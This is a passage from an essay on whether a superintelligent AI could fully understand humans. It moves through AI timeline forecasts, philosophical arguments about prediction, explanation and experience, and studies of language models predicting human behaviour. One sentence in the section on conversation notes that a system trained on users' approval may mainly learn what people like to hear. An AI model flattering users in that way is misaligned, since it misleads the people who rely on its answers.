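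The difference in milestones explains part of the gap, since a superhuman AI researcher could exist years before AI outperforms professionals in every such job. But the AI Futures Project gives roughly even odds that AI will beat *top* experts at virtually everything before 2028, which sounds at least as hard as the panel's milestone. Timing also matters, since the panel answered in April and May, half a year before METR published its assessment.

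The AI Futures Project also relies on a model in which automated research speeds up further research. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) describe one of the project's methods as their favourite. It takes the speed-up AI gives programmers, subtracts 1, and assumes the remainder keeps doubling at a regular rate. A speed-up of 1.5 becomes 2, then 3, then 5, until AI can replace the programmers altogether. Someone who expects a single jump, or a long delay at the tasks AI finds hardest, would reject that extrapolation and get a much later date from the same evidence.

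Small changes in the inputs change these forecasts a lot. In February, another model by Kwa predicted that AI would automate 99% of AI research around 2032. The AI Futures Project's record is mixed. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* that progress on measurable quantities was at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, a figure they later revised to 75%. But after METR's assessment, the group judged that the speed-up from AI was five months ahead of the scenario.

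The panel's question also covers therapists, diplomats and managers, who have to understand people to do their jobs well. A system could take over AI research in 2027 and still need many more years to outperform the best of them.

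## What it would mean to understand humans fully

An AI system that outperformed the best therapists and diplomats would understand people better than people do, at least for the purposes of those jobs, but it might still be far from understanding them completely. "Understanding" also covers several different things, because it's possible to predict what someone will do without knowing why, or to know why without knowing how it feels.

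### Prediction, explanation and experience

Predictive understanding is the ability to predict what people will do. Suppose a polling model predicts votes from the kind of car each voter drives, and gets most of them right. It doesn't explain why people voted as they did, since hardly anyone supports a party because they drive a pickup truck. If the government gave everyone in a city a pickup truck, the model would wrongly predict a landslide.

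Explanatory understanding would avoid that mistake. It means knowing why people act as they do, well enough to say what would happen if conditions changed.

People also make good judgements they can't explain. Sotala retells the story of a fire lieutenant whose crew was spraying water on a kitchen fire with little effect. The lieutenant felt something was wrong and ordered everyone out. The floor collapsed as soon as they had left, because the main fire was in a basement he didn't know about. He first attributed his decision to extrasensory perception, and later worked out that the room had been too hot and too quiet for a small kitchen fire.

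Historians often have the opposite problem: they can explain an event but could not have predicted it. In June 1914 a Bosnian Serb student shot Archduke Franz Ferdinand in Sarajevo, after the archduke's driver took a wrong turn and stopped near him. A historian can explain how the killing, the alliances and the mobilisation plans led to a world war, but nobody at the start of that year could have forecast the wrong turn.

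Experiential understanding is knowing what it is like to have a human experience. A widow knows what her grief is like but may not be able to say why it is worse on some days, or how she will feel in a year.

### One person and a society

Someone could understand every member of a society without understanding the society. In a bank run, each customer may be easy to understand, because she withdraws her money if she thinks others will. But whether the run starts depends on who hears which rumour first, which isn't a fact about any one customer. Conversely, an insurer can forecast roughly how many drivers will crash next year without knowing why any particular driver will.

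Experiential understanding applies to a society only through its members. People experience events such as revolutions, but a country presumably has no experiences of its own.

### Better than people, or complete

If a man's wife correctly predicts 70% of his decisions and a machine predicts 85%, the machine is superhuman at predicting him but still gets 15% wrong. Sotala points out that limits on prediction don't imply that people are anywhere near those limits. Understanding can also be complete without being superhuman, as with people's understanding of noughts and crosses.

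In *Understanding Phenomena*, the philosopher Kelp defines complete understanding of a thing as fully comprehensive and maximally well-connected knowledge of it, and measures lesser understanding by how close it comes to this. No one has come close to knowing another person in this sense.

Hubert and Malfatti (2022) argue that ideal understanding must be true, representationally accurate, intelligible, reasonable to endorse and, in their term, "fitting". They deny that it has to yield new predictions. If they are right, the historian's failure to forecast the war doesn't by itself count against the historian's understanding of it.

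### A perfect simulation that nobody can interpret

Suppose someone owns a perfect simulation of a woman named Anna and her surroundings, down to the last atom, but can observe only the simulated Anna's behavior. The owner can run the simulation forward to see what Anna will do tomorrow. They can also offer the simulated Anna a job in another city, see whether she takes it, then change the salary and try again.

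Whether the owner understands Anna depends on what understanding is. According to Kelp, "explanationists" hold that knowing explanations is the key to understanding, while "manipulationists" hold that understanding essentially involves being able to manipulate certain representations. A manipulationist might say the owner partly understands Anna, because the owner can change the simulation and get correct answers. An explanationist would say the owner doesn't understand her at all. That seems closer to the truth, because the owner learns each answer separately and doesn't know what connects them. Still, a superintelligence with such a simulation could run millions of experiments on it, and would have a far better chance of finding the explanations than any psychologist.

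A model that predicted all of Anna's choices could still miss her reasons. Suppose it correctly predicts that she will turn down a job. She might do so because her mother is ill or because she is afraid of failing. If her mother recovered, Anna would take the job in the first case and refuse it in the second. A model that predicts only what she *will* do can't distinguish these cases. One that predicts what she *would* do in every possible situation contains enough information to tell them apart, although someone would still have to query it about the right situations.

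Suppose a machine knows every state of a grieving man's brain. It can predict what he will say at his wife's funeral and explain why he won't throw away her coat, but it has never grieved. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Qualia* quotes a similar case that the philosopher Herbert Feigl described in 1958. A Martian with no compassion or piety watches people commemorate the armistice. It has no acquaintance with the feelings behind their behaviour, but it can already predict everything they do and say, so if it is missing something, more prediction won't supply it.

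### What it is like to be a bat

The best-known argument that outside knowledge leaves something out comes from Nagel (1974), in *What is it like to be a bat?* It goes roughly like this:

1. A creature is conscious if there is something it is like to be that creature.
2. Bats are conscious, and most of them perceive the world mainly by sonar, using the echoes of their own shrieks.
3. To form an idea of what an experience is like, one has to take up the point of view of the creature that has it, at least roughly.
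4. People have only their own experience to imagine with, and no human sense works like a bat's sonar.
5. So people can form only a sketchy idea of what it is like to be a bat.
6. Scientists with quite different senses could all study a bat's brain and agree about it, so their findings don't depend on the bat's point of view and don't supply it.

Someone who imagines flying around at dusk and hanging upside down in an attic learns only what it would be like for a *person* to behave like a bat. Nagel concludes that nobody yet understands how the mind could be physical, not that it isn't.

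He also considers the reverse case, in which Martians who are nothing like us study humans. They might learn more about the human brain than we ever will and still be unable to conceive of what it is like to be human, but they would be wrong to conclude that there was nothing precise to conceive of. A superintelligence without human-like experience would be in the same position.

Nagel's argument still allows for partial understanding. For him, a point of view belongs to a type of creature and isn't private to one individual, which is why people can often know what others are feeling. He suggests that someone who knew what it was like to detect objects by clicking their tongue or tapping a cane, as blind people can, might roughly imagine having a bat's sonar. But he accepts that even our understanding of other people is only partial. If complete experiential understanding means knowing exactly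 what it is like to be someone else, humans don't have it either.

Nagel hoped that philosophers could develop an "objective phenomenology", a way to describe experiences to beings that can't have them. For example, one might explain to a person blind from birth how colours resemble and differ from each other. He expected such explanations to capture some of the structure of experience but always leave something out. A superintelligence might develop them much further than people have, even if it had never seen a colour.

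### Mary's black-and-white room

Jackson (1982) imagines a man named Fred, who sorts ripe tomatoes into two groups that look identical to everyone else, because he sees two colours where other people see one. We could learn everything about his eyes and brain and still not know what the extra colour looks like.

Mary is in the reverse position. She is a brilliant scientist who has spent her life in a black-and-white room, studying colour vision through a black-and-white television. Then she leaves the room and sees something red.

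1. Before she leaves, Mary knows everything physical about human colour vision.
2. When she first sees red, she learns something about what other people experience.
3. So she didn't know everything about human colour vision before.
4. So some of what there is to know isn't physical.

In a 1986 version of the thought experiment, which the University at Buffalo's *Jackson quotes* (2009) reproduces, Mary's knowledge of "everything physical" includes all of completed physics, chemistry and neurophysiology, and what causes what. A superintelligence could hardly know more about the brain by studying it from the outside.

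Most of the debate concerns step 4, which contradicts physicalism, the view that the world is entirely physical. But a superintelligence could be missing something even if physicalism is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates the claim that Mary lacked some *knowledge* from the stronger claim that she lacked some *fact*, and many physicalists accept the weaker claim. Most other people seem to accept it too. In a 2022 survey, 82% of respondents said that Mary in her room would not know what it is like to see red, though the popularity of this intuition doesn't show that it is correct.

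Having an experience may not be enough, either. The philosopher Martine Nida-Rümelin imagines Marianna, who leaves a black-and-white room for one with abstract paintings and coloured furniture, but no view of the sky. Marianna now knows several colours by sight, but she might think the sky looks to other people the way a red chair looks to her. A machine with its own experiences would likewise have to find out which of them, if any, matched the ones people have.

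### What Mary gains

Daniel Dennett replies that Mary learns nothing, and that we think otherwise because we underestimate how much she already knows. Suppose someone tries to fool her with a blue banana. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Knowledge Argument Against Physicalism* describes how she could scan her own brain, see that it is in the state that blue things cause, and so name the colour correctly. A defender of the knowledge argument can answer that she has only just found out what blue looks like.

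In *Postscript to "Mad Pain and Martian Pain"*, Lewis (1983) argues that Mary gains abilities rather than information. Someone who has tasted Vegemite, a yeast spread, can recognise the taste, imagine it and predict whether she would want a second helping of Vegemite ice cream. No one would expect science lessons to teach those abilities. Lewis compares people to a machine that stores facts and makes a template of each pattern it encounters. If the machine has a full description of a pattern but no template for it, it lacks an ability but is not missing any information.

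Critics reply that Mary's new knowledge resembles knowledge of facts because she can reason with it, for instance by concluding that if seeing red is like *this*, it isn't like *that*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes a person who can't imagine colours but, while staring at something green, seems to know what green is like.

Other physicalists think Mary comes to know an old fact in a new way. Suppose John is in Amsterdam but thinks he is in Venice, and has forgotten that he is John. He may still know that John is in Amsterdam. When he realises that *he* is in Amsterdam, he learns something, but not a new fact about where anyone is. Similarly, Mary may already have known in scientific terms the fact that she now knows through experience. It is difficult to explain what her new way of thinking about red consists of without appealing to something non-physical.

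Jackson himself abandoned the argument in the late 1990s. Seeing red leaves a memory trace that lets a person know later what red is like. In *Postscript on Qualia*, Jackson reasons that because this trace has purely physical causes, we have no good reason to think that Mary learns anything beyond the physical. He came to believe that someone could, in principle, deduce the redness of red from enough physical information. He suggests that it seems otherwise because the senses give us complicated information about our own inner states so quickly and easily that it feels like contact with something simple and extra. He ended up agreeing with Lewis about what changes for Mary.

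These views have different implications for a superintelligence:

| What Mary gains | A superintelligence without human-like experience | One that can put itself into the same states |
|---|---|---|
| A non-physical fact (Jackson in 1982) | Lacks some facts about people, however much it knows about brains | Can learn those facts |
| Abilities (Lewis, and Jackson later) | Can know every fact but can't imagine the experiences | Gains the abilities |
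| An old fact in a new way | Can know every fact, but not in the way people do | Can know the facts in both ways |
| Nothing (Dennett) | Can work out what the experiences are like | Has a quicker way to the same knowledge |

Only Jackson's original view implies that a superintelligence would be missing facts. If Lewis is right, it would be missing abilities instead, and it could make up for some of them by recognising grief from a brain scan and predicting a mourner's behaviour by calculation.

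### Sharing an experience

A machine might not have to live through an experience to know what it is like. Jackson thinks false memory traces would be enough, and Lewis also allows for artificially produced traces.

Dennett describes a robot, RoboMary, whose colour vision is limited to shades of grey. The robot looks at a tomato, calculates what state full colour vision would have put it in, and puts itself into that state. RoboMary now knows what seeing red is like for it, without having seen red. Alter, in *Phenomenal Knowledge Without Experience*, objects that this isn't deduction from physical facts. He compares it to learning that the angles of a trapezoid add up to 360 degrees from a device that puts your brain into the state of knowing it, instead of from a proof. This is a good objection in a dispute about physicalism, but it matters less here because Alter accepts that RoboMary ends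 up with the knowledge.

However, RoboMary only has to work out how a robot of its own design would respond. A superintelligence built very differently from a person might have no internal state that feels like grief. It could simulate a grieving man instead, but nobody knows whether the simulated man would really grieve. Even if he did, the machine running him wouldn't automatically know what his grief was like, just as a hospital doesn't feel its patients' pain. It would have to turn his memories into something it could use to imagine grief for itself.

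Knowing what an experience is like also comes in degrees. *Knowing What It Is Like* (Cath 2024) calls this knowledge "gold" if it comes from having the experience, "silver" if it draws on similar experiences, and "bronze" if it comes only from sources such as testimony, novels or theories. A soldier has gold knowledge of what war is like. An ambulance officer who has treated terrible injuries can get silver knowledge by reading soldiers' accounts and relating them to her own memories. A machine that had read every war memoir but had no experiences at all would have only bronze knowledge.

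Cath adds that complex experiences such as grief consist of many different experiences over time, and a person can imagine only a few of these at once. A widow knows her own grief but not every other kind. A machine that could share the experiences of thousands of mourners would know more about what grief is like than any human does, so experiential understanding could also be superhuman.

### Theory or simulation

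Philosophers and psychologists disagree about how people understand one another. Suppose a friend misses a flight by five minutes. According to the "theory theory", you work out how she feels from general knowledge about people, much of it unconscious, such as the knowledge that they get upset when they narrowly miss getting what they want. According to simulation theory, you imagine yourself in her situation, notice how annoyed you would be and conclude that she is annoyed too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk psychology as mental simulation* (2017) describes this as simulating her mental states in your own mind. This differs from the simulation of Anna, which ran on a computer rather than in its owner's mind.

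The modern dispute began in 1986, when the philosophers Robert Gordon and Jane Heal separately argued for simulation. Stich and Nichols's *Folk Psychology* describes this as a challenge to the received view that people rely mainly on an internal theory to understand each other. Psychologists who studied how children learn that other people can have false beliefs took different sides. Joseph Perner, one of these psychologists, first argued against simulation and later defended a mixture of the two views. A mixture seems plausible, because people can predict how someone with a fear of buttons will behave without ever having felt that fear, and can sense that a remark would be embarrassing without knowing any rule about embarrassment.

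If people rely mainly on a theory to understand each other, a mind built differently could learn that theory and improve on it, as it could with physics. But if they rely mainly on simulation, such a mind would be at a disadvantage, because its reactions would be a poor guide to ours. For example, a system that can restore itself from a backup might badly misjudge how people feel about death if it started from its own attitude to being switched off. It would instead need to build and run a separate model of how humans think.

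Simulation theory doesn't imply that this is impossible, since it is a theory about how humans understand each other. But it may explain why they need so little evidence to do so. Each person already has a human mind to use as a model, and a machine would have to make up for the lack of one with data.

### Definitions

To say that a superintelligence would "fully understand" humans could mean any of several things, which the following terms keep apart:

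- **Predictive understanding** is the ability to say what a person or a society will do. It is complete if it gets everything right, however far ahead.
- **Explanatory understanding** is knowing why people act as they do, including what they want, well enough to say what would happen if conditions changed. It is complete if it covers every cause and reason and how they fit together.
- **Experiential understanding** is knowing what it is like to have a human experience. It is complete if it covers every experience exactly as the person has it.
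- **Superhuman** understanding is better than any person's or, on the stricter definition of superintelligence, better than that of a large group of experts. A system can be superhuman at one kind of understanding and poor at another.
- **Full understanding** of humans is complete understanding of all three kinds for individuals, and complete predictive and explanatory understanding of societies.

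## How a machine could come to understand people

The argument that a machine could reach superhuman understanding of people, even if not full understanding, runs as follows:

1. Human minds are physical systems, so what people think and do has causes that a machine could in principle learn.
2. People leave vast records of what they say and do.
3. People often misreport the causes of their own behaviour, so the human standard isn't very high.
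4. A system with more data, more memory and better reasoning than a person would learn more from those records.
5. So such a system would understand people better than people do.

The argument covers predictive and explanatory understanding, but not experiential understanding.

Minds are physical, so understanding them is possible in principle, but that doesn't make it possible in practice. The weather is physical too, and nobody can say whether it will rain on a given day next year. Sotala lists YouTube, e-mail lists, forums, blogs and social media as places where an AI system could download examples of social interaction. But a shepherd who can't read or a diplomat who never writes anything down leaves almost nothing there.

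### How well people understand themselves

The best-known evidence that people misreport the causes of their behaviour is in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977), a review of experiments in which psychologists changed people's behaviour and then asked them about it. In one, people who were afraid of snakes looked at slides while listening to what they thought was their own heartbeat. The sound sped up when a slide warned of an electric shock, but not when a slide showed a snake. Afterwards they went closer to a live boa constrictor than people who had heard the same sounds and thought they were just noise. Yet when the experimenters asked how much they feared snakes, their answers showed no sign of change.

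In another experiment, participants who felt they had freely chosen to write an essay against their own opinion shifted towards the essay's view. They then reported that they had already held their new opinion a week earlier.

Nisbett and Wilson conclude that people explain their behaviour by picking a plausible cause, not by observing what went on in their minds. These explanations are right when the real cause happens to be obvious. Critics replied that Nisbett and Wilson's article never defines the mental processes that people supposedly can't report on, and that a reanalysis of one supporting study found that people did have access to them. So self-reports are probably unreliable but still have some value.

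Professionals who assess other people don't set a very high standard either. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) describes Paul Meehl's 1954 review of about 20 studies that compared predictions by experts, mostly clinical psychologists, with those of simple statistical formulas. The formulas were more accurate in almost every case, though they used only part of the experts' information. In 1970 Lewis Goldberg asked 29 clinicians to judge from personality tests which of 861 patients were psychotic and which were neurotic, then built a formula to imitate each clinician. On new cases, the formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated. A formula always gives the same result for the same evidence, while a clinician's judgment may vary from day to day.

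A machine can beat some experts just by being consistent, without any new insight into people, but a formula that sorts patients doesn't explain their illness.

If people's explanations of themselves are often wrong, many of the explanations in the records are wrong too. A system that studied what people write about why they left their jobs might learn only which reasons sound plausible to people.

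### What more memory would add

Sotala thinks of expertise as mental representations, learned structures that let an expert notice what matters in a situation, know what to expect and imagine how things could develop. The simulations people run in their heads have only around three causal factors and six steps. One professor used three factors (inflation, unemployment and foreign exchange) to predict fairly accurately how Poland's economy would respond to the change from socialism to a market system. Less sophisticated experts could name only two factors and relied mostly on their ideology.

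Unemployment rose more slowly than the professor expected, probably because the government was less ruthless about closing unproductive plants than it had said it would be. A machine could add the government's caution as another variable and rerun the simulation. Computer models already handle thousands of variables, though Sotala expects that combining many kinds of knowledge in one simulation would take far more memory and computing power.

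This supports the claim that a machine could reason about people better than they do, as long as it knows which factors to include. The professor had left out how much nerve some politicians had, which he learned by watching what they did.

### Five ways to learn about people

Language models learn from text by predicting the next word. To convincingly continue a quarrel between a couple when one of them has had an affair, a model has to keep track of who knows about it. Sotala compares this kind of learning to the way chess players study published games, guessing each move before they look it up. A machine can do the same with a recorded conversation, guessing each reply before checking it.

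Text covers more lives than anyone could read about, but it mostly records the parts people put into words. Kahneman and Klein describe nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit who could spot life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive, and at first couldn't say how. Interviewers who went through specific cases with them found a range of cues. Some weren't in the medical literature yet, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. A model that had read every medical textbook would have missed some of these cues and might have misread others.

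In conversation, an AI system can ask follow-up questions and see how people respond to what it says. It can also talk with far more people than any human could. A therapist who holds 25 sessions a week, 45 weeks a year, for 40 years will hold 45,000 sessions. A system with 100 million conversations a day would have that many in 39 seconds. But users choose what to reveal, and the system rarely learns what happened next. Someone who asks whether to leave her husband may never come back to say how it went. If the developer trains the system on users' approval, it may mainly learn what people like to hear.

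Experiments on consenting people are the best way to find causes, because the researcher can change one thing and see what difference it makes. Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, trained language models on 2.9 million responses from 400,491 participants in 210 experiments. On new studies, their best model's predictions matched the spread of human answers 26% better than before this training. A machine that designed its own experiments could learn even faster by choosing the questions it was least sure about. But it couldn't randomly assign children to parents, and people may behave differently when they know they are being watched.

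A developer can also simulate a population by having models play thousands of voters or customers. This can show what follows from an assumption, for example that one rumour is enough to start a bank run if every customer copies her neighbours, but not whether real customers behave that way.

Simulated people can also look more realistic than they are. *Diversity Without Fidelity* (2026) distinguishes a "solver", a model optimised to resolve a problem correctly, from a "sampler", a model meant to behave as people would. In one of its simulated negotiations, agents based on DeepSeek V3.2 with reasoning on softened their positions in 93% of runs, and no two runs went the same way. The paper concludes that reasoning made a faulty sampler look like a working one. Describing a particular person to the model doesn't seem to help much either. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*,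 Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) gave models details such as participants' age, nationality, education and clinical diagnoses, and the models got almost no better at predicting what those individuals did.

A detailed model of someone's brain might reveal thoughts that the person never expressed, which a machine could only infer using the other methods. Nobody has built one of a human brain. The model would also need a body and surroundings to respond to, and someone would still have to find the explanations in it, as with the simulation of Anna. The person would presumably have to cooperate with the scanning, so this method would cover few living people and hardly any who have died.

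A system could combine these methods, for instance by forming a hypothesis from text, testing it on volunteers and using the result in a simulation. It could still only guess about people who left no record, based on what it knew of similar people.

### Feedback in seconds and in decades

Klein had spent much of his career admiring experts' intuition and Kahneman had spent his finding faults in it, but to their surprise they mostly agreed about when to trust it. The environment has to be regular, meaning that the available cues have a stable relationship to what happens next. The expert also needs a chance to learn the regularities through long practice with quick, clear feedback. Firefighting and medicine are fairly regular, while the prices of individual shares and long-term political events are hardly regular at all. Poker is uncertain but still regular, because the best moves reliably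 improve a player's chances.

Only some judgements about people meet these conditions. Someone who tells a joke knows within seconds whether it worked. A manager who hires someone may find out in a year whether the choice was good, and never learns how the rejected candidates would have done.

People can remain confident in their judgments even when feedback is poor. As a young man in the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could tell how well each would do. Statistics from the training school showed that the assessments had almost no predictive value, but he still felt he understood each candidate. He named this the "illusion of validity". A machine that rarely learns how things turned out could be just as confident without good reason.

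AI research often has much better feedback than research on people. If a computer needs ten seconds to check a proof, it can check 8,640 a day. Someone who wants to know how a certain kind of upbringing affects adults has to wait about 18 years. Studying a million families at once gives a million results, but they all arrive after 18 years, and only then can the researcher test an idea the results suggested. A century has room for five such rounds. With a national policy such as a tax cut, it's also hard to know what would have happened otherwise, because nobody can run the same decade again without it.

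Old records let a machine test predictions about people's lives without waiting years for the results. If a study followed children from 1970 into middle age, a machine can read about their early years, predict the rest and check its predictions the same afternoon. Sotala similarly argues that the need for interaction wouldn't necessarily limit how fast an AI system learns. That seems right for everyday conversation, where examples are plentiful. It is less convincing for learning how upbringing affects people, because the children in such a study weren't randomly assigned to their parents and grew up without smartphones.

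How regular an environment is also depends on the observer. Weather forecasting relied mostly on guesswork until meteorologists had a good theory. Sotala thinks the behaviour of individuals could similarly become more predictable to a more capable observer.

### Would skill at AI research carry over?

One view is that general reasoning carries over to people because models are trained on human text. A model that learns from novels, court records and forum arguments has to learn something about people. The "theory theory", which holds that we understand other people by using a theory of how minds work, also supports this view, since a system that gets better at building scientific theories should get better at theories of people too.

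Comparisons between models give it some support. *LUDIUS* (2026) tests how models handle everyday encounters between people and robots. GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 did best overall, and success depended more on reasoning than on carrying out decisions. All the models were worse at reasoning about what another person knew or believed than at recalling past information. The gap was 6.6 points for Fable and 34.1 for the much smaller Qwen3.8-27B.

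The opposing view is that AI ability grows fastest where a computer can check the answers, so a system could become brilliant at research but remain ordinary at judging people. *SimBench* (2025) found that models' skill at simulating people had a correlation of 0.94 with scores on a test of broad knowledge and reasoning, but only 0.48 with scores in competition mathematics. But with only eight models, the 0.48 figure is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.3 to 0.9.

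Such correlations can't settle the question, since a newer model has usually had more of every kind of training. Training one model in different ways is more informative. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, trained a model only on mathematics. When they rewarded it for correct answers, its average mathematics score rose from 27.7 to 53.8, and its average on tasks such as answering questions in conversation and following instructions rose from 45.7 to 53.2. When they instead had it imitate another model's worked solutions, its average on those non-mathematical tasks fell to 21.1. So training on mathematics can improve other abilities, depending on the method, but none of the tests measured social reasoning.

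Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, compared mathematics with conversation more directly. They trained copies of a small model on 5,000 prompts each, and used two kinds of reward:

| Training | Mathematics (MATH500) | Programming (HumanEval) | Conversation (AlpacaEval 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 |
| Mathematics problems, with a reward for correct answers | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 |
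| Conversation, with a reward from a model of human preferences | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 |

Training on mathematics improved conversation less than half as much as training on conversation did. But training on conversation improved mathematics almost as much as training on mathematics did. Another AI model judged the conversations, though, and a system can write replies that people like without understanding those people well.

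Theory of mind is the ability to work out what others believe, want and intend. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on three sets of theory-of-mind questions. Models trained to reason at length did better than comparable models on one set and worse on another, with mixed results on the third. On the hardest set, which includes questions about what one character thinks another thinks a third believes, OpenAI's o3 scored 0.838 at its lowest reasoning effort and 0.693 at its highest.

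Gong and colleagues conclude that progress in mathematics and programming doesn't fully transfer to social reasoning. But they limited answers to 2,048 tokens wherever they could, and one model's errors on the hardest set clustered at 8,000 to 10,000 characters, about the length of that limit. The limit may therefore have cut off some of the answers counted as failures. In *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) found that reasoning models coped better with changes to a test's wording or details. They think this is because the models find the right answer more reliably, not because they have a new kind of social reasoning.

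Training a model to be right may make it worse at predicting people, who are often wrong. Binz and colleagues collected 25.9 million responses from 208,021 participants in psychology experiments and measured how much probability models gave to each response. Raw language models got better at predicting the responses from one generation to the next. Post-training, the stage that turns a raw model into an assistant, made them worse, and reasoning training had the largest average effect (0.14 standard deviations). In one family of models, the decline caused by training to follow instructions grew from 0.02 to 0.16 over four generations.

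These effects are small, and the test measures how closely a model imitates people, not what it would predict if asked to think about them. A model that imitates people poorly might still predict them well, just as a mathematician who can solve a puzzle may know that most people will get it wrong.

Training aimed at social skill has had mixed results. *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind* (2025) reports that small models rewarded for correct answers to theory-of-mind questions learned quirks of the test instead of a general skill. *Social-R1* (2026) did better by rewarding models for following the stages of human social reasoning, and its small models matched or beat much larger ones. Binz and colleagues also tested Centaur, a model trained on an earlier collection of psychology experiments, and found that it had become 0.28 standard deviations better at predicting people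 on tasks it wasn't trained on.

The evidence suggests that better general reasoning helps a machine understand people, but that practice on problems with checkable answers helps much less than practice on people. No study has tested whether this still holds for a system far better than humans at research.

Transfer may not be necessary, however, if Chalmers is right that a superb designer can build systems with abilities the designer lacks. A system that excelled at AI research could train a successor on data about people, much as Centaur was trained. This would work best for predicting reactions that volunteers can give within an hour.

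## How well AI predicts people now

Predicting a group's behavior is much easier than predicting one person's. Suppose 60% of customers renew a subscription, and nothing a company can observe separates those who renew from those who don't. If the company guesses that 600 of its next 1,000 customers will renew, it will be within 30 of the right number about 95% of the time. For any one customer, its best guess is that they will renew, which is wrong 40% of the time. The total is easier to predict because chance differences between customers mostly cancel out.

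### Choices in the laboratory

Centaur, the model trained on psychology experiments, predicts people's choices one at a time. To make it, Binz, Akata and colleagues wrote out 160 experiments as plain text, including more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people (*Centaur*, 2024 preprint; published in *Nature* in 2025). The tasks included gambles, memory tests and learning which of several slot machines pays best. The researchers then trained Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model from Meta, to predict each choice from the text before it, which took about five days on one processor.

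Centaur was tested on a tenth of the participants, whose data had been held back from training. On average, it gave a probability of 64% to the choice a person made, compared with 56% for Llama without the extra training and 57% for the specialised models that psychologists had built for particular tasks. These averages are geometric means, converted from the paper's logarithmic scores. Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one experiment.

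The text given to Centaur included the person's earlier choices in the same task, which made prediction easier, since someone who has picked the left-hand machine nine times will probably pick it again. So Binz and colleagues also had Centaur play some games itself, with only its own earlier choices in the text. In one game, some people repeat whatever choice was just rewarded, others plan ahead, and others do a bit of both. Centaur's runs showed the same range of strategies.

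Centaur also improved on Llama in experiments that differed from those it had trained on. One was a game from its training with flying carpets in place of spaceships, and another added a third slot machine to a game. On logic problems based on a law-school admission test, Centaur gave people's answers an average probability of only 19%, against Llama's 15%.

Critics mostly object to the claim that Centaur is a model of the mind. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that it models behaviour without cognition, since it proposes no mechanism and would probably fit any data with enough statistical regularity, even data that didn't come from people. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) adds that a system that thinks and one that doesn't could produce the same outputs, so matching outputs can't show that Centaur works as people do. Binz and colleagues do have some evidence beyond matching outputs,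 because Centaur's internal activity was better than Llama's at predicting brain scans of people playing one of the games. But two systems that keep track of recent winnings would look alike on such a test even if they used the information differently.

The critics seem right about explanation, but their point doesn't undermine Centaur's predictions. Centaur has some predictive understanding of people in laboratory tasks, and psychologists could use it to find choices that their theories ought to predict but don't.

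### Copies of particular people

A "digital twin" is a language model given information about a real person and asked to answer questions as that person would. In 2024, Joon Sung Park and colleagues built twins of more than 1,000 people from two-hour interviews. They reported that the twins matched people's answers on a standard social survey 85% as accurately as the people matched their own answers when they took the survey again.

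A much larger test had weaker results. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) used twins of people who had each answered over 500 questions on topics including their personality, finances and reasoning. Across 19 new studies, 1,784 of these people and their twins answered the same questions, which covered 164 outcomes, such as whether they would share a particular article or apply for a particular job.

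| What the model had about each person | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| No model, random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |

Accuracy here measures how close the twin's answer was to the person's. If the person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the twin scores 0.833. Random answers score 0.629, so the twin's 0.748 is only 0.119 better than chance. Twins given 500 of a person's answers were barely more accurate than twins given no information about the person.

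Correlation measures whether people who gave higher answers than others had twins who did the same. It is 1 if the twins' answers rise and fall exactly in line with people's, and 0 if there is no such relationship. The detailed information helped more on this measure, but a correlation of 0.197 means the twins accounted for only about 4% of the variation between people (0.197²). Park's team reported a much higher correlation, but calculated it across questions for each person. A model can score well that way by predicting agreement with statements that nearly everyone agrees with.

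The twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes, and were closer to the answers of a model with no personal information than to those of the people they were supposed to copy. The twins were also too accurate on factual questions, which they tended to answer perfectly. In a classic experiment, people stick with whatever option is preselected, and the twins did too. But when researchers tested the same tendency in a new way, the twins didn't show it, probably because the classic result was in the model's training data and the new one wasn't.

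Averaging the twins' answers doesn't cancel out errors they all share. Their average answer was typically 0.35 standard deviations from the human average, about as far off as the average of eight to ten real people would be.

These results came from GPT-4.1, but switching to GPT-5, DeepSeek or Gemini 3 Pro didn't improve them. The highest correlation in any version was 0.232, from GPT-4.1 with its randomness turned off. Twins based on Centaur did worse than those based on GPT-4.1, although Peng and colleagues caution that the cause could be Centaur's older base model or how they formatted the questions.

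### The results of experiments

Models do much better at predicting what an experiment will find, because most experiments compare group averages. *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, a 2024 working paper by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, covers 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans, with 476 effects in total. GPT-4 simulated how a range of Americans would respond to each version of an experiment, and the difference between the average simulated answers was the predicted effect. These predictions had a correlation of 0.85 with the real effects, and were at least as accurate as human forecasters' predictions.

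A later version of the study, published in *Nature* in 2026, found that the correlation stayed high for experiments that were not public when GPT-4's training data ended, so the model can't just have been remembering results. But the economist Steve Bickley points out that GPT-4 predicted effects about twice as large as the real ones. This can happen even when the correlation is high. If three messages shift opinion by 1, 2 and 3 points, forecasts of 2, 4 and 6 correlate perfectly with the real effects. Combining GPT-4's forecasts with people's forecasts worked better than using either alone.

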